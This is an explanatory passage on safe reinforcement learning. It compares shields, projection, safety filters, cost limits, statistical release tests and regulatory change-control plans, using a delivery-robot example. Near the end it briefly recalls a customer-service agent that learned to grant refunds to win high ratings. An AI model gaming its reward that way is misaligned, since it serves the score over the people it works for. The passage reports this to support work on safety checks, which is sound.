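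Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check. For each possible action a, it calculates a margin:

b(a) = B − Q(z, a)

B is the unspent part of the cost budget, and z is a numerical summary of the history and the present situation. Q is the predicted total cost from now on if the agent takes action a. Several networks predict this cost, and the program uses the highest prediction. An action with a negative margin would probably overspend the budget, so the program multiplies its probability by e^b. It doesn't reduce the probability of actions with a margin of zero or more. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

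Suppose the robot has 10 near misses left in its budget. The program predicts 12 more if it takes the shortcut now and 9 if it takes the long route, so the margins are −2 and 1. If the network alone would take the shortcut 90% of the time, the shortcut's weight falls to 0.9 × e⁻² = 0.12, while the long route's weight stays at 0.1. The robot still takes the shortcut 55% of the time, although the program predicts that this will exceed the budget. If each near miss counted as 5 instead of 1, in both the budget and the predictions, the shortcut's margin would be −10 and the robot would almost never take it. The number assigned to each near miss therefore acts as a penalty weight, even though the method appears not to have one.

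Kwon and colleagues also tested a strict version that allows only actions with a margin of at least zero. If no action qualifies, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The strict and softer versions performed similarly in most tasks, and the researchers preferred the softer one because it is less sensitive to prediction errors.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks that differed from the training tasks, and compared it with the same kind of agent without the check. The table shows averages for three of the five tasks.

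| Task | Reward: without / with check | Cost: without / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a goal in a dark room | 0.62 / 0.90 | 1.66 / 0.87 |
| Four-legged ant | 247.8 / 324.4 | 1.34 / 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 252.8 / 154.3 | 1.84 / 0.35 |

The half-cheetah became much safer but lost 39% of its reward. The program's predictions were least accurate on this task, which may have made the program too cautious. In the other two tasks, a simulated point robot and a car had to find their way among hidden obstacles. Both had higher costs with the check than without it at first. Costs were lower with the check only from the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car. Those early episodes would matter for a delivery robot, because it would be among people from the start.

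The method comes with a proof that the best margin available at the next step is at least b − Δ − Lε, where b is the margin of the chosen action, Δ is the error in the cost prediction, ε is the error in predicting the next situation and L is the sensitivity of the cost prediction to that second error. If these errors reduce the margin by 0.1 at every step, a margin of 2 could be gone after 20 steps. The softer version can still choose an action with a negative margin, and Kwon and colleagues state that the proof doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run. When they varied the budget, most violations occurred at budgets close to zero, where even a small error can cause the system to exceed the budget. A site that tolerated almost no near misses would have a budget in that range.

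## Comparing and combining the approaches

Most experiments on safe learning compare a method with a learner that has no safeguards or with similar methods. Only a few test different kinds of safeguard on the same task, and most of those use simulated robots.

### Three ways to correct an action

Shields mask or replace unsafe actions. A safety check can also use projection, which changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. If the delivery robot is limited to 2 m/s and its network outputs 3 m/s, replacement might apply the brakes, while projection would set the speed to 2 m/s.

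Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in 2023 on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor (a four-rotor drone). Replacement did best, although it is comparatively simple to build. Training also improved when the learner lost some reward each time the check intervened.

Projection has a weakness that may partly explain this ranking. Proposals of 3 m/s and 5 m/s both become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show that 3 is closer to a safe speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this "action aliasing". Its effect depends on where engineers put the projection. If they build it into the policy as a last layer, the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed speed would change the actual speed. Above the limit, the actual speed doesn't change, so the network gets no correction. If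 they treat the projection as part of the environment, a second network estimates the future reward of each proposal. Its estimates are imprecise, so in practice they vary between proposals above the limit, and the policy still gets some correction.

The researchers tested both designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and the energy management of a building. With an algorithm whose policies always pick the same action in a given situation, the environment design did clearly better than the built-in design on three tasks and about equally well on the pendulum. They then penalised the gap between the proposed and the corrected action. If the corrected speed is 2 m/s and the gap is squared, proposing 3 m/s brings a penalty of 1 and proposing 5 m/s a penalty of 9, so the robot can learn which way to adjust its speed. With remedies of this kind, the built-in design matched or beat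 the environment design on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

The main results use the best of four penalty weights for each task, so a designer who has to guess the weight would probably do worse. On the pendulum, a large weight greatly reduced the environment design's performance.

### Filters and cost limits on the same tasks

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared safety filters with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). A safety filter does the same job as a shield, but works directly with continuous positions and speeds instead of a simplified model with finitely many states. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In another, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square.

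One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car could still avoid a crash. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. The comparison also included an ordinary learning algorithm whose only safeguard was ending a run at the first violation.

The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or the unfiltered learner. CPO had the most violations on the goal task, and the unfiltered learner had the most on the circle task. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the other two. CPO had not finished learning within the shared training budget. With more time, its reward caught up on the goal task, but on the circle task it stayed below that of the learner with the simulating filter.

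These counts start when the car begins to learn its task. The researchers had already trained the fallback and the danger estimates in a simulator, and the counts exclude any crashes there. That is reasonable for a car with a good simulator, but a site without one would have to get its filter some other way.

Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the best performance a system can eventually reach. A perfect filter changes only actions that could take the system out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever, and it replaces them with safe ones. No filtered policy can therefore beat the best safe policy, and that policy is still available because the filter leaves its actions unchanged.

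The comparison is with policies that never fail. If the delivery robot could not see whether the path was clear, it would earn 10 per delivery with a perfect filter, compared with 11 under the managers' average limit at p = 0.02. The proof also assumes that the environment's probabilities and rewards stay fixed, so it does not cover much of what an adaptive system has to cope with.

### Policies that depend on their filter

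A policy can learn to rely on a safety filter's corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some controllers trained without a filter and lost reward for each violation. Others trained with a filter, started only from states that the filter could keep safe, and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The table shows the average return out of a possible 250.

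| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| No filter | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

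The filter nearly eliminated violations during training. Its effect on the final return is less certain, because the best filtered controller beat the best unfiltered one by only 4 points, and each controller's returns varied by about 14.

Removing the filter after training sharply reduced the return at the lower weights. With a weight of 1, it fell from 214.1 to 31.2. With a weight of 10, it stayed the same. Every controller broke the limits when it flew without the filter, even those with the highest weights, so the return alone does not show whether a controller still needs it.

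Controllers that had trained without a filter had the opposite problem, losing up to 22 points when the researchers added one, partly because the filter stopped them from cutting outside the permitted area. Some also "chattered", repeatedly trying to cross a limit and being pushed back, which made the flight jerky. Training with the filter reduced this. Each training step took about five times as long, but controllers trained with filtering and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster.

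In tests on a real drone, the best filtered controller scored 316.1 out of 375. The unfiltered controllers scored 263.5 without a penalty and 311.7 with one. During training in a simulator with added noise, the filtered controller still had violations in 6.3% of steps. The filter allowed for a model error of 0.0515, and its guarantee doesn't cover larger errors. The largest error the researchers had measured was 0.1267, but they chose the lower figure because there were many outliers.

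### Penalties that make a policy timid

Penalizing a policy when its filter intervenes makes it depend less on the filter, but a large penalty can make it avoid useful, safe actions. In the drone experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the return from 214.1 to 202.4. In the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, where the best route passes close to obstacles, every form of penalty slightly worsened the results of one of the two algorithms.

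The delivery robot shows when this happens. In the earlier example, the shield sends the robot by the long route on the 20% of trips when people are near the path, and a robot that always proposes the shortcut earns 11.6 on average. If each intervention costs it m, its average becomes

11.6 − 0.2m

When m is above 8, this is less than the 10 the robot earns on the long route. The robot then stops proposing the shortcut, even on the 80% of trips when the path is clear, and loses 1.6 per delivery without becoming safer.

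This assumes the robot chooses its route before it knows whether the path is clear. If it gets the shield's detector reading first, it can propose the shortcut only on clear trips, earn 11.6 and never incur the penalty, however large m is. So it makes sense to give the policy the same information as the shield before adding a penalty for interventions.

### The approaches side by side

The table compares the approaches in their usual forms.

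| Approach | What must be known beforehand | Violations while learning | When the environment changes | How a failure shows | Changing a limit after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | How to measure harm and how heavily to weigh it | Yes, the system learns from them | The weight may become too low or too high | More harm, if somebody measures it separately | Choose a new weight and retrain |
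| Cost limit | How to measure harm and how much to allow | Usually | The penalty adjusts, but late | Measured cost above the limit | Change one number, then wait for the policy to adjust |
| Update limit | A safe earlier version; for SafeAdapt, also which actions are unsafe | Yes, in new situations | Old behaviour persists, even if it is outdated | Failed tests on old tasks, or slow learning | Train a new safe version as the anchor |
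| Rule layer | The rules and how to detect the facts they mention; for a shield, also a model | None, if the rules, facts and model are right | The rules still apply but may no longer prevent harm | Many blocked actions, or a stuck system; wrong facts and norm avoidance leave no recorded breach | Edit the rule, with immediate effect |
| Restricted exploration | A safe starting point and how sharply results can vary | Few, if the assumptions hold | Actions that used to be safe may be dangerous | No progress, or harm from an action classed as safe | Tighten at once, but test again before loosening |

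Rule layers are the easiest to change after release. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, argue that engineers should handle new requirements by editing a readable specification instead of retraining the policy. If a tool starts to need a supervisor's approval, a new rule can block unapproved use from the next action. With a constrained learning method, the engineers would have to optimise the policy again and couldn't easily tell which later changes in behaviour came from the new rule.

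Their paper is a proposal without experiments. They acknowledge that the policy may still need some retraining after an edit, and that an edit can fail if its terms don't match what the system can observe. For example, a ban on using the path in icy weather would do nothing if the robot couldn't detect ice.

### How safeguards interfere with one another

A shield can disable a self-adjusting penalty. Suppose the robot has a cost limit of d = 0.01 and its multiplier has settled at λ = 100. The managers then add a perfect shield. The measured cost drops to zero, and each update lowers λ by 100 × 0.01 = 1. After 100 updates λ is zero, and the robot proposes the shortcut every time. Without the shield, the penalty would have stayed in place. If the shield later fails at p = 0.02, λ takes another 100 updates to return to 100. During those 100,000 deliveries, the robot has 1,000 more near misses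 than its limit allows.

One remedy is to count blocked proposals as a cost, but the limit then needs a new value. At p = 0.02, with people near the path on 20% of trips, one blocked trip in ten would have ended in a near miss. A limit of 0.01 near misses per delivery therefore corresponds to about 0.1 blocked proposals per delivery.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield may also mask the loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. An update limit can help by keeping the policy close to an earlier, safe version, while the shield covers hazards that version never learned about.

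Some methods use an update limit to extend a safety estimate from an old policy to a new one. Anisimov and colleagues describe SPoRt, which limits how much more likely each action may become compared with a base policy. If no action becomes more than α times as likely, a sequence of T actions becomes at most α^T times as likely, and so

Pr_new(violation) ≤ α^T × Pr_old(violation)

Suppose the old policy has a 0.1% chance of a violation and α = 1.1. The bound is 0.26% for 10 actions and about 12% for 50. From 73 actions onwards it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Keeping the change to each action small is therefore weak evidence of safety in a long task.

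### Testing an update before release

A designer can also let the system learn freely and test each new version before it goes live. Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, build this test into learning. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the framework to a 2019 paper by Philip Thomas and colleagues. The user sets a limit on unwanted behaviour and an acceptable chance of error δ. A typical version works like this:

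1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that no safe update was found and keep the old policy.

The split matters because a candidate chosen for its clean record will look safer than it is. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a near-miss rate of 2%, twice the limit, and each has made 100 deliveries. Each policy has a 13% chance of having no near misses, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is 94%. An algorithm that picks the cleanest record would therefore almost always choose a policy with no recorded near misses, and that policy would probably have some in new data.

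The test can also cover performance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes algorithms for digital marketing that guarantee a minimum expected return with probability at least 1 − δ. It also classifies the earlier work on tuning a drone's controller with a Gaussian process as an approximate member of the same family.

A strict test rejects many good updates. With 1,000 held-back deliveries, a 1% limit on near misses and 95% confidence, an exact test passes a policy only if it has at most four near misses. A policy with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only about 44% of the time. More data would raise this figure.

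A confidence of 95% means that an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of released policies are safe. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, with a near-miss rate just above 1%, and the other 100 are safe, with a rate of 0.5%. About 26 of the unsafe candidates and 44 of the safe ones pass the exact test, so over a third of the released policies are unsafe. A team whose training method usually produces unsafe candidates can't rely on the test alone.

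*Conformal Policy Control* notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it produces but can't regulate one that somebody else has already trained. A site that buys its robot's policy from a supplier would need a different method to make that policy safer.

### Testing a policy without running it

If the robot has to make 1,000 deliveries with the candidate to test it, people face the risk before the result is in. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead estimates the candidate's safety from data collected by the policy already in use. It gives each recorded action the weight

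π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

so that actions the new policy prefers count for more. Suppose the old policy took the shortcut on 1% of deliveries and the candidate would take it on 25%. Each recorded shortcut trip then has a weight of 25. In 10,000 deliveries at p = 0.02, the old policy has about 100 shortcut trips and 2 near misses, which gives an estimated cost of 2 × 25/10,000 = 0.005 per delivery. This is the correct figure for the candidate.

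The estimate depends on only 100 of the 10,000 deliveries. If the old policy never took the shortcut, the records contain no information about how the shortcut performs. In tasks with many steps, the weights multiply, so a run whose actions are twice as likely under the new policy at each of ten steps has a weight of 1,024. A few unusual runs can then largely determine the estimate.

The paper uses a Student's t-test to turn these estimates into an upper bound, adding a margin based on how much the estimates vary. This is risky when harm is rare. If the records contain no near misses, the estimates, their variation and the bound are all zero. Every candidate would then pass, even one that took the shortcut on every delivery. At p = 0.02, 100 shortcut trips have a 13% chance of producing such a record. An exact test is safer for rare yes-or-no harms. It accepts a limit of 1% only after the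 candidate itself has made at least 299 deliveries without a near miss.

Tests on old data also assume that the future resembles the past. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the average of past performance with a forecast. If a policy's near-miss rate was 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 0.9% over five months, its average is 0.7% and looks acceptable, but the trend points to 1.0% next month. The method forecasts a new policy's performance in this way and releases the policy only if the forecast passes a statistical test.

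This works for changes that continue smoothly. If the path is empty for a month of holidays and everyone returns on the same Monday, the trend will not predict their return.

### Official rules for planned changes

The FDA has a similar procedure for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A law passed in December 2022 explicitly authorizes the agency to approve such plans. The agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024, but its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

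In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The explanation covers the data, the retraining and the results an update must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may need a new application. The guidance covers updates the software makes automatically and those engineers release by hand.

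The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach in Article 43(4). After any substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Article 15(4) adds a duty to limit biased feedback loops.

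These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer proposes the evidence and the regulator or assessor judges it. Unlike a Seldonian algorithm, neither set prescribes one statistical test or a value of δ. This allows for harms that are hard to count, but the quality of the check depends on the plan. A plan for the delivery robot could permit any route policy that keeps to walking pace on the path, uses the shortcut for at most half of all deliveries and passes an exact test on new data. A plan containing only the sentence "the robot will improve its routes" would allow almost any change.

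The methods that set limits in advance fit these rules best. With a fixed shield or a certified box of weights, an assessor can know what later versions cannot do, provided the assumptions of the proof hold. It is much harder to describe in advance what a self-evolving agent will do with tools it hasn't written yet.

### Checks on a system that never stops learning

If the robot keeps updating its weights while the managers study a test result, they approve a version that no longer exists. This change is harder to notice in agents with a memory, because they can change without anyone releasing an update, as the customer service agent did when it learned to give refunds to get high ratings.

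Each update is also another chance to approve an unsafe version. At thirty updates a week, a test with δ = 5% could pass an average of 1.5 unsafe versions a week if every candidate were just over the limit. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5% over a year, δ would have to fall to about 0.003%, and each update would then need 1,030 clean deliveries instead of 299. The data must also be new each time. If engineers keep choosing candidates by their results on the same held-back records, those records become part of the training data and the test loses its value.

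The robot may also change the conditions that the test measured. People who see it stop reliably may start walking closer to it, which would raise the near-miss rate even though the policy is the same. Monitoring after release can detect this, but only after new near misses occur or other signs appear, such as people coming closer to the robot.

The simplest way to keep test results valid is to separate learning from use. A fixed version makes the deliveries while a copy learns from the records, and the copy replaces it only after passing the test. The system then adapts no faster than it can be checked. If the robot makes 100 deliveries a day and each new copy must complete 299 supervised deliveries without a failure, an update takes at least three days. If the copy learned about ice on Monday, the robot would still be driving with its old policy on Wednesday.
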